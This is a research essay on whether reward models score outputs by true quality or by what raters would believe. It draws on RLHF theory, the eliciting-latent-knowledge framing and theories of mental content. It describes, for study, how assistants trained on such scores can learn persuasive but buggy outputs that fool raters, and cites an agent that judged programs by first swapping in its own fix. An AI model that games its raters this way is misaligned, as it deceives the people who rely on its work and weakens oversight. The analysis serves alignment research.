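# Internal evidence that could show whether a reward model tracks output quality or predicted rater belief

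## Reward models and the two things their scores could follow

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs, usually with a single number for each. Developers of chatbots and coding assistants rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The developers collect many of these choices, train a network to predict them, and then use the network's scores in place of human judgement when they train the assistant. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

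The raters who make the choices can be people or AI systems. In the standard recipe, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), they are human annotators, a language model instructed to judge, or both. Both kinds of rater make mistakes, so a score trained on their choices could follow either the quality of the output or the rater's belief about it. The quality hypothesis is that the score follows how good the output is, as far as the reward model can detect, and the rater-belief hypothesis is that it follows how good a rater would believe the output to be. For most outputs the difference doesn't matter, but it does where raters are wrong. An assistant trained on the scores gets better at whatever they follow, and on the rater-belief hypothesis that includes making mistakes that raters don't notice.

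### How the score comes about

The usual starting point is a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned to predict text. It reads text in small pieces, or tokens, and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These intermediate numbers are its activations. An ordinary language model uses the last layer's activations to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that prediction stage and put a single weighted sum in its place:

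r = w·h + b

Here h is the list of last-layer activations at the final token of the output, w (the reward direction) is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant and r is the score. Nadaf (2026) applies this formula in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an openly available model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in h. Nadaf also splits the score into a contribution from each layer. The formula implies that two outputs get the same score if their activations differ only at right angles to w. The network can therefore compute something about an output, such as whether a program works, without the score reflecting it.

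Training sets the weights. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out, the standard method borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = eʳ turns this into

P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

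Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. For each pair in the data, training then tries to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.69 when the two outputs tie, 0.05 when the rater's choice leads by 3, and 3.05 when the other output leads by 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the factor that scales each pair's effect on the weights, which is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. This factor is close to zero when the model confidently agrees with the rater and close to one when it confidently disagrees.

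*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the technical report on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, describes a recent large reward model. The developers added the linear predictor to a language model with 72 billion parameters and trained it on human choices in a single pass through the data, after finding that longer training brought no gain. They treat the resulting score as a proxy for the quality of a response. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously says that the score stands for "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using" on the outputs sampled for training. The loss doesn't favor either description, because it includes the rater's choice but has no term for whether the rater was right.

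Developers use the score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the assistant's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In selection, the assistant produces several outputs for the same request, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Some current reward models write a critique before they give a verdict, but these critiques are a poor guide to what the scores follow. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such critiques with ones that people had written about the same outputs. Across the models tested, about 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and for one small model the figure was 44%. A critique counted as flawed if it was unlike what the human annotators wrote, so this check also depends on raters'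 judgment.

### A program with a subtle bug

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A correct program compares every pair of numbers. A program with a subtle bug skips pairs of equal values, when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself. Given the list 2.0, 2.0, 5.0 and a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly answers "no". *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) uses this bug to illustrate how easily readers miss such errors.

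Three variables describe the case. Y is whether the program is correct. P is whether its explanation is persuasive (confident, well laid out, with a tidy walk-through) or plain. B is whether the rater believes the program is correct. P can change B without changing Y. The table gives the four combinations of Y and B, with the kind of explanation we would most expect in each.

| Program (Y) | Rater's belief (B) | Likely explanation (P) | Score on the quality hypothesis | Score on the rater-belief hypothesis |
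|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | either | high | high |
| bug | bug | plain | low | low |
| **bug** | **correct** | persuasive | **low** | **high** |
| **correct** | **bug** | plain | **high** | **low** |

Only the cases in the bold rows can distinguish the hypotheses, and such cases are not rare. Kaufman and colleagues showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that checks a function's result) that a language model had written. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. For the function in the example above, 17.6% of those who saw an incorrect assertion caught it. Comments explaining the assertion did not help overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers did worse than with an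 exact comment, yet they were more confident than programmers who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). This is an example of P affecting B, though with single lines of code and not whole programs.

In an older experiment on whole programs, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave student programmers ten minutes per program and let them run their own tests. Before any RLHF, the students misjudged 31.3% of the programs and accepted 29.6% of the incorrect ones as correct. The paper's better-known claim, that RLHF made wrong programs more convincing and raised the second rate to 47.9%, is disputed. The reward in the programming task also came from a pair of simple unit tests, not a learned reward model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training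 code had truncated the text of about a third of the programming problems before the assistant saw them. When they reran one of the paper's question-answering experiments with the full texts and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where the original had shown no improvement. The increase in human error therefore looks doubtful, but they did not repeat the human study, so the baseline error rates stand.

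AI raters can err by accepting wrong work or by rejecting correct work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes. All 90 had passed a benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong. The models could run code, but they still accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort setting, and the smallest model at low effort accepted 78%. (Two of the three researchers belong to a company whose product relies on AI code review.) The opposite mistake dominates in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), where a coding agent judged 300 simple programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. The session logs show that in nearly all the runs where it used commands, the agent first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that. A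 score that follows rater belief would thus depend a good deal on which rater supplied the labels.

### Why agreement with raters settles little

The obvious way to evaluate a reward model is to hold back some of the raters' choices and count how often the score agrees with them. This count can't distinguish the two hypotheses in the first two rows of the table, because both predict the same choice. The other two rows can distinguish them, but the difference is hard to detect in an overall agreement rate. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one buggy program, and pick the correct one 900 times. A score that follows quality perfectly agrees with the raters on 900 pairs. A perfect rater-belief score agrees on more, but not all 1,000, because some rater errors are lapses of attention that no model could predict. If 60 of the 100 errors are lapses and persuasive explanations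 caused the other 40, the rater-belief score agrees on 940. The two agreement rates then differ by four percentage points, and a slightly better or worse network could easily shift the rate by that much.

Lapses and predictable errors also affect training differently. Over many comparisons of the same kind, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when σ(r₁ − r₂) equals the share of raters who choose output 1. If lapses lead 10% of raters to pick the buggy program, the best fit still scores the correct program higher, by log 9, or about 2.2. If 70% of raters prefer a persuasive buggy program to a plain correct one, the best fit scores the buggy program higher by about 0.85. If a network orders every pair by quality, the pairs that raters got wrong produce the largest gradients. With unlimited data, the loss therefore favours the rater-belief hypothesis wherever raters' errors have a recognisable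 cause. Formal work on simulating the evaluator makes this point more precise. Real reward models train on limited data, often seeing it only once, and may meet few pairs of this kind. How they score such pairs depends on how they generalise, which the loss alone does not determine.

People can and should test the score directly on programs whose correctness is known, and some do. Lambert notes that several benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy in domains with known answers, and one could fill such a benchmark with persuasive buggy programs and plain correct ones. Even then, the results can be ambiguous. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that a reward model's scores for correct and incorrect answers to a set of school mathematics problems overlapped substantially. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they followed what a rater would believe or the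 network could not tell which answers were right. The second explanation is compatible with the quality hypothesis.

The bigger problem is that the correct answer isn't always known. Shen and colleagues revised 11 of their 90 labels when they rechecked them after the reviews, and for 32 of the 55 wrong code changes, it was unclear whether the original request required what the failing test checked. These were only small changes to a well-known open-source project. For a very large program, or a research argument that no expert can follow to the end, nobody can fill in the Y column, so nobody can find the rows where Y and B differ. A score that followed quality on every test people could build might follow something else on these outputs. Evidence about how the network computes its score is one of the few things that might still apply to them, which is the reason to look inside the network.

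### Tools for looking inside

The first of four common tools in this work is the probe, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. One could run a reward model on a few thousand programs whose correctness, Y, is known, fit a probe to the activations, and test whether it predicts Y for new programs. If it does, correctness can be decoded from the activations, though Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causes.

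Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without listing properties in advance. It is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into a reward model and found, among others, a feature that responds to calculations and programming. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that the dictionary may lack the concept a researcher is looking for.

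Ablation and patching change part of a network's activations during a run to measure how the output changes. Ablation replaces those activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs, while patching replaces them with the activations from a different input. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate patching on a network that classifies sounds. When they copied the activations of one early module from a run on a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a run on a recording of rain, the network's answer changed to "vacuum cleaner". With a reward model, researchers could copy activations from the run on a correct program into the run on a buggy version, keep the explanation the same in both, and measure how much the score rises.

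## Quality and predicted rater belief defined apart

The two hypotheses need sharper definitions before any of these tools can test them. "Quality" could mean how good an output is, or how good the network is able to recognize it to be. A score that seems to track the rater's belief might only track features that usually go with approval, such as length.

### Four things a score could follow

Let x stand for a request together with the output under evaluation, for example a program and its explanation. A score could follow any of these:

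1. True quality, Y. For programs this is correctness, as before, with 1 for a correct program and 0 for a buggy one.
2. The model's own best estimate of quality, q. This is the probability that Y = 1, given everything the network works out about x.
3. The rater's predicted belief, b. This is the probability that a rater who has examined x thinks that Y = 1, again as far as the network can work it out.
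4. Surface cues, c. These are features such as length, headings or a confident tone that went with approval in the training data. A score can follow them without any estimate of correctness or of belief.

No network can track Y exactly, because it has only the text and a fixed amount of computation. The quality hypothesis is therefore about q, and the rater-belief hypothesis is about b. Three buggy programs show how the four quantities can differ.

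| Program and explanation | Y | q | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bug that the network detects, persuasive explanation that fools the rater | low | low | high | high |
| bug too subtle for network and rater, plain explanation | low | high | high | low |
| obvious bug, long and confident explanation | low | low | low | high |

When both the network and the rater miss a bug, a high score is compatible with either hypothesis. No rater would be fooled by the program with the obvious bug, so a high score for that program is evidence against both hypotheses and suggests that the network is responding to surface cues.

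Existing reward models respond to surface cues. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among those raters chose, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated several such cues experimentally and found that preference models (reward models and automated judges) disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. A model that predicted rater belief well should disagree with people less often than that, unless these judges differed a lot from the raters who labeled the training data.

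Other findings are harder to classify. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them favoured answers that agree with the user, though four newer models did much better than an older one. If a score rises when an answer repeats a user's mistake, the reward model could be using agreement as a cue, or it could be tracking b, since raters may well make the same mistake.

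Belief also differs from taste. A rater who likes short variable names or a friendly tone isn't wrong about anything, and two raters can agree that both programs work and still choose differently. In a simple model, the appeal of an output to a rater is v·b + t, where v is how much the rater cares about correctness and t is how much the rater likes everything else. A reward model that predicts choices perfectly has to include t. If its score rises when an explanation becomes friendlier, the increase may reflect taste rather than any belief about the program. What readers like may be a large part of a poem's quality, which is another reason to use correctness as the test case.

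It is easy to confuse a cue with a taste, and length is an example. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between score and length. Both methods lowered overall agreement with raters and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer response.

We should expect real scores to be mixtures, something like

r ≈ αq + βb + γc + t,

with weights that vary from one kind of request to another. For most training pairs, q, b and c all favour the same output, so training can strengthen the score's dependence on each of them. The mixture also depends on how informative the labels are. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a public dataset of human choices after randomly swapping some of the labels. With the original labels, the correlation between score and length was 0.16. With half the labels swapped, so that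 they carried no information, it was 0.39.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

The distinction between q and b has a well-known precursor in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, has learned to predict what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. A second part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the reporter's training answers, but only in cases simple enough for them to be sure.

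Two different reporters would get all of those cases right. The direct translator finds the predictor's variables that represent where the diamond is and translates them into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and predicts what a person who saw them would conclude. They disagree if a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") compares two cases with the same video, one with the diamond in place and one without. The human simulator reports that the diamond is there in both cases, and only the direct translator tells them apart.

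In a reward model, the text of the program and its explanation corresponds to the video, and correctness corresponds to the diamond. A persuasive explanation that hides a bug corresponds to tampering with the camera. The pretrained network corresponds to the predictor. The reward direction, together with any changes that training on raters' choices makes to the layers below it, corresponds to the reporter. A direct translator is then a reward model whose score follows q, and a human simulator is one whose score follows b.

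The analogy is weaker in one respect. The predictor in the story must represent the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera will show. But a language model can often predict the next token of a program without working out whether the program is correct, so it may have no representation of correctness for a direct translator to report.

The name "human simulator" can also mislead. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a reply to the report, argues that such a reporter need not aim to please anyone or contain a separate model of a person. It may instead reach its own answers by reasoning much as people do. A reward model could likewise check programs as a hurried reader does and miss the same bugs. In that network, q and b would be equal, and no tool could recover a better estimate because the network never computed one.

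Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a person who trains an AI system to recognise strawberries by pressing a button whenever one is on a pedestal. Each label results from a chain of events in which a strawberry is present and the person sees it, classifies it, and presses the button. A concept further along the chain fits the labels at least as well as "strawberry" does, because it also covers cases where a plastic strawberry fooled the person. For reward models, the chain runs from a correct program to a rater's belief to a recorded choice.

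Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic error favours the human simulator, but they see several promising ways to reduce errors, such as training a critic to point out what the rater may have missed. They worry more that the human simulator also fits labels with no errors. *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that a network that already predicts human behaviour for other purposes could reuse that ability to predict labels. This applies to language models, whose training text includes a great deal about how people react to what they read.

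*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a mathematical version for RLHF. Its human judge sees only part of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. The paper proves that if comparisons are unlimited and events fully determine what the judge sees, RLHF learns how good the events are according to that belief, up to a constant. This is b together with taste.

### Two theorems about simulating the evaluator

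Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the 2021 argument into theorems. One of their examples, a system that learns from an engineer's labels to label code as correct or incorrect, is very close to our case. They treat the system as an agent that receives information x and answers a question about a variable Y. An evaluator judges the right answer to be E, and the agent earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise.

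They distinguish three kinds of answer:

- A truthful answer equals Y.
- An honest answer is the value of Y with the highest probability under the agent's own model of the world.
- An evaluation simulator's answer is the value that the evaluator most probably takes to be true.

These correspond to Y, q and b. "Honest" is a technical term here and implies nothing about intentions. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and the referee's answer is honest but not truthful when it repeats a call they got wrong. They also prove that an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question.

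An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training, the most probable verdict given x differs from the most probable truth given x. If the evaluator makes such a mistake, then by Theorem 5.1 every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose that a program almost certainly has a bug, but its explanation persuades 70% of raters that it is correct. The answer "correct" earns 0.7 on average and "bug" earns 0.3, so an optimal agent answers "correct". As with the Bradley–Terry loss, occasional random lapses by raters don't have this effect.

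Theorem 5.2 covers training in which the evaluator never errs but would err on some cases outside the training data. The proof compares a goal that rewards the most probable truth with a goal that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no errors in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals there. If the training method does not favour any of the agents that perform equally well, it may produce an agent with either goal. An agent whose goal is agreement with the evaluator goes wrong on exactly the cases where the evaluator errs.

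Several assumptions matter for how far this reaches:

- A robustly capable agent is optimal. In the full definition it adopts the best policy for every change in its environment, which no trained network does.
- Theorem 5.2 assumes indifference: as far as the developers know, training could produce any of the equally capable agents.
- The agent and the world share one set of variables, which sets aside any mismatch between human and model concepts, and the agent never misperceives its input.
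- The evaluator sincerely gives its best guess and reasons from a correct model of the world. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic.
- The theorem about learnable mistakes also needs the agent's answers not to affect the world it is asked about, and the best policy to depend on how that world behaves. The condition on answers holds for a reward model that learns from a fixed set of pairs, since its scores don't change the programs.

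Theorem 5.2 follows almost directly from its indifference assumption. If two agents fit the training data equally well and training could produce either, we can't be sure of getting the honest one. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting the dishonest one, but it does show that no amount of care in labeling can guarantee a score that follows quality.

### 950 labels against 1,000

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of programs, each with one correct and one buggy program. They always choose the program they believe is better, but in 50 pairs a persuasive explanation convinces them that the buggy one is better. A score that perfectly tracks quality would match 950 of their labels, while a score that perfectly tracks rater belief would match all 1,000.

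Under the Bradley–Terry loss, training favours the rater-belief score. If the quality score gives every correct program the same lead, its lowest average loss is 0.199 per pair, at a lead of log(950/50), or about 2.94. The rater-belief score can bring its loss towards zero by widening its leads. If the raters had made no mistakes, both scores would match all 1,000 labels and both losses could approach zero, which is the tie in Theorem 5.2.

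A score other than rater belief can also match all 1,000 labels. A network could rank programs by correctness, except for buggy programs that skip pairs of equal values and come with a tidy walk-through. If that exception covers the 50 pairs, the network's loss can approach zero too. The network would then reproduce the raters' mistakes on this kind of program, but not necessarily the mistakes they would make about a research argument. The full statement of Theorem 5.1 covers agents that are optimal on the training data, so it establishes that they copy the mistakes in that data. Ruling out the exception requires the stronger assumption that the agent is optimal under every change.

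The theorem is also too lenient. Its agent gives a single answer and earns 0 or 1, so the theorem counts a mistake only if most raters make it. A reward model, however, learns from how often raters choose each output. Suppose 10% of raters prefer a plain buggy program to a correct one, and 30% prefer a persuasive buggy program to the correct one. Most raters are right in both cases, so there is no learnable mistake in the sense of Friedl and colleagues. But the best fit scores the plain buggy program 2.20 below the correct one and the persuasive buggy program only 0.85 below it, a 1.35 advantage for the persuasive bug. A developer who uses these scores to select among faulty outputs would get the persuasive one.

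### Whether the theorems apply to trained reward models

Real training uses finite data and favors some rules over others, so a preference for simple rules could outweigh a worse fit. In the example, the quality score's total loss over the 1,000 pairs is about 199 nats, or 286 bits. If training traded simplicity against fit bit for bit, it would favor the quality score whenever describing the raters' blind spots took more than 286 additional bits. With 100,000 pairs and the same error rate, the threshold would be about 28,600 bits. Gradient descent doesn't make this calculation explicitly, but simplicity does seem less likely to outweigh the worse fit as the data with the same predictable errors grows.

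Christiano and colleagues argue similarly in an appendix that if training favours the honest reporter when the labels are perfect, it will still do so when a small fraction of them are wrong. They suggest, for instance, that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, the error rate should be well below 1 in 10,000. The rate in the example above is much higher, at 1 in 20. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study erred more often still, although nobody has measured how many of their errors were predictable.

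It isn't obvious that quality is a simpler target than predicted rater belief. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that with perfect labels, "just figure out the answer" is simpler than predicting what people think, because the prediction is an extra step. Christiano and colleagues give counterexamples. Translating from a very large and alien predictor could take a more complicated rule than imitating a person does. A penalty on computation could also favour predicting what a person will believe, since a model can sometimes do that before working out what is true. This seems quite plausible for programs, because noticing that an explanation is clear and confident takes less computation than tracing what the code does with equal values.

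Pretrained knowledge could help a reward model track quality. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that in many cases reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, also suggests that pretrained knowledge could help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from the labels of a GPT-2-level model. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, so it didn't merely copy its supervisor. One proposed explanation is that training stopped before the stronger model had absorbed its supervisor's errors. Nvidia's developers trained their reward model with a single pass through the data, which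 may have a similar effect.

Whether a student improves on its supervisor depends on which errors it can fit. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theory in which a strong student improves on a weak supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that learn a weighted sum of fixed features under a squared loss. The student's error consists of what it could not represent even with perfect labels and the part of the supervisor's error that its features can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error does not affect the student. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the supervisors' largest errors lie outside what the student can represent.

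A reward model that trains only a reward direction on top of a frozen language model is also a weighted sum of fixed features, although it uses a different loss. The result suggests asking whether the activations contain features that predict the raters' mistakes. They very probably contain features that predict mistakes due to tone or length, because language models need such features to predict text. Features that predict mistakes due to a rater's particular gaps in knowledge may be missing or too complicated to learn from a few examples.

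Experiments with corrupted labels partly support this picture. In Wu's study, swapping 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model stayed close to its uncorrupted baseline on two benchmarks after 25% random corruption. Such noise resembles lapses, which are also harmless under the theorems. Wu then swapped 30% of the labels in two systematic ways. Swapping labels on the pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the pairs with the largest differences left it mostly intact. An optimal learner could have copied either pattern, so the second result shows that real reward models don't copy every systematic error.

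There is less direct evidence on the error that matters most here, where raters reliably fall for a particular sort of output. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers biases that depend on a rater's condition, argues that reward models are likely to absorb errors that push in a consistent direction. In its example, the bias raises the share of raters who prefer an output from 50% to 53%. This adds only 0.12 to the best-fitting score difference, but across a whole class of prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also reports that reward models tend to memorise erroneous patterns, and that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

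Wu's data also show that real training is far from the theorems' optimum. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and the figure for the dataset's own researchers and annotators was 63%. With labels this unstable, no reward model could match nearly all of them, and many small effects of belief would be lost in the noise. We therefore expect Theorem 5.1 to hold roughly for common mistakes with simple causes, and to be of little use for rare or intricate ones.

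### Why internal evidence could still help

Theorem 5.2 applies to training methods that depend only on behaviour. If two reward models give the same scores on all the training pairs, comparing those scores can't distinguish them, but examining their activations might. The theorem would not apply to a method that used such evidence to prefer one model over the other. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback for future work, but they offer no such method.

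The proof of Theorem 5.1 relies on the agent having an accurate model of the truth even while its answers follow the evaluator. If something similar held for reward models, a network whose score followed b would also compute q, and researchers could try to read q from its activations. But these proofs derive the agent's model of the world from its optimal responses to every possible change. They don't show that the model sits in a particular layer or is easy to decode. A finite network that learned only to predict raters' choices may never compute a better estimate of correctness than predicting those choices required.

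The theorems also don't imply that a simulator has a different internal structure. Friedl and colleagues define it by its answers, so the definition includes both a network with an explicit model of the rater and one that merely shares the rater's blind spots. Christiano and colleagues discuss ways to recognise a simulator by its structure, but warn that a familiar concept such as "the diamond is in the room" may correspond to a very complicated function of the activations. In that case, a reporter could in effect create the structure researchers are looking for.

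## What makes an internal finding count as evidence

If researchers found a direction in a reward model's activations along which correct programs scored high and buggy ones low, they would probably call it the model's "correctness" state. But raters recognise most correct programs, so during training the state would also have been high for programs that raters believed to be correct, and "rater belief" would be almost as good a name. Philosophers have long argued, using a frog as their stock example, about what makes a state of a brain or a machine represent one thing and not another that regularly occurs with it.

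### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that passes in front of its eyes. Suppose that in its habitat these things are nearly always flies, so the habit keeps it fed. The state of its visual system that triggers the snap could represent a fly, food, or simply a small, dark, moving thing. What the state represents determines what counts as a mistake. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, considers a frog that swallows a lead pellet. If the state means "fly", the frog's visual system has made an error, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", it has not. One can also deny the error by widening the content to "fly or pellet".

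The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to neural networks. A state correlates with many things besides the one a researcher has in mind, and correlation alone doesn't determine which one it represents. In a reward model, a state that seems to represent "correct" might instead represent "correct, or buggy in a way that raters miss". If raters accept every correct program, this is the same as "raters believe it is correct".

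Fred Dretske's account of content starts from information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, for Dretske, a state indicates a condition if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given suitable background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that only people ring doorbells. A state that occurs without the condition doesn't indicate it, so indication can't be mistaken. To allow for error, Dretske added that a state represents whatever selection or learning recruited it to indicate.

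Even this doesn't always give a single answer. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that point to magnetic north, steering them down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. The magnets indicate the sediment only by indicating north. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacteria upward, it is unclear whether the magnets have misrepresented anything, because their function could be to indicate north or to indicate the sediment.

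Ruth Millikan calls whatever uses a state its consumer. On her account, the state represents what had to be true on the past occasions when using it helped the consumer to survive selection. The frog's prey-catching system helped only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state represents food, and swallowing a pellet that isn't food is a mistake. The state can have this content even if it was often wrong, as long as it was right often enough to be useful. Karen Neander also appeals to selection, but concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. She argues that the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting them.

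### An awkward result for reward models

A trained network has no evolutionary history, but Landau and Keren cite Nicholas Shea's argument that states can also acquire functions through learning from feedback. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models can meet the requirements of such theories.

If we apply Millikan's account to a reward model, the consumer is the reward direction, and the selecting process is training, which keeps weights that lower the loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, using a state that followed correctness would have raised the loss on the 50 pairs that raters got wrong. Matching the raters' judgement made a state useful across all the pairs, so its content would be rater belief. The rater-belief hypothesis would then be true by definition of every reward model that learned from raters' choices, whatever the network computes.

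This argument leaves out two possibilities. In the other 950 pairs, a state could have been useful because of the whole chain: one program was correct, the rater noticed, and the rater chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this difficulty with a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The change increases oxygen uptake, which lets the animal reach higher ground and richer pasture, and selection favoured the gene because of all these effects. The state may also have arisen in pretraining, before the labels were used, because it helped to predict text about programs. In that case, training on raters' choices may only have connected it to the score.

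Dennett's example of a coin detector suggests that such cases may have no deeper answer. An American vending machine enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. Its owners then ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal. Nothing inside the machine changes, but its job is now to accept Panamanian coins, and a US quarter counts as a fake. For Dennett, what the state means depends on what people selected the machine to detect. A reward model can be selected for more than one thing. A developer might train ten models on raters' choices, which selects for agreement with raters, and then keep the one that does best on programs with known answers, which selects for correctness. Dennett holds that when two readings of a function are both well supported, there is no fact about which one is right. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* resists this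 conclusion because it seems to conflict with the best theories in cognitive science.

If we extended Neander's account from perception to reward models, it would make the rater-belief hypothesis false by definition, whereas Millikan's would make it true by definition. The network's only inputs are the request and the output. A rater's belief about that output can't cause the activations, so on her account no state could represent it. Either theory would therefore settle the question without anyone having examined a network.

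A developer needs to know which property the score follows when output quality and predicted rater belief differ. That question has an answer even if the question of what the model's internal state means does not. Philosophers who disagree about what the frog's visual state represents all expect the frog to swallow the pellet. *How Frogs See the World* proposes to test theories of content by whether they fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. By that standard, researchers should call a state "correctness" if that label predicts the state's values and their effect on the score better than "rater belief" does. Knowing the mechanism helps because it supports predictions about untested cases. For example, someone who knows that the frog's visual system can't detect nutrients can predict what the frog will do with a plastic bead.

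Because training rewards agreement with raters, there is some reason to expect, before looking inside a reward model, that it tracks predicted rater belief. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that one can't infer how a system achieves its objective from the objective alone. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A network trained to predict raters may likewise track correctness, because raters are usually right.

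### Four standards for a "correctness" state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state of a language model is enough like a belief to count as one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The standards are also useful for checking a state that is supposed to represent correctness in a reward model, although a state that represented rater belief could meet several of them too.

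Accuracy requires that the values decoded from the state be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. For a reward model, this means the values should distinguish correct programs from buggy ones where the network ought to be able to judge. This standard is necessary but weak, because a state that tracks rater belief can also meet it. If raters are right about 900 of 1,000 programs, a state that perfectly represents their belief is also right about 900. Researchers can test accuracy only on items with settled answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that other properties coincide with truth on such items, for example "true and believed by most Westerners". For programs, one such property would be "correct, and a careful reviewer can see that it is".

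Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their datasets contained no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected a feature that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

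The state's errors can be more informative than its accuracy. Suppose the state and the raters are each wrong on 100 of the 1,000 programs. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about ten by chance. If they share 90, "rater belief" looks like the better label for the state. An overlap of 30 would be harder to interpret, because the network and the raters can independently miss the same subtle bug.

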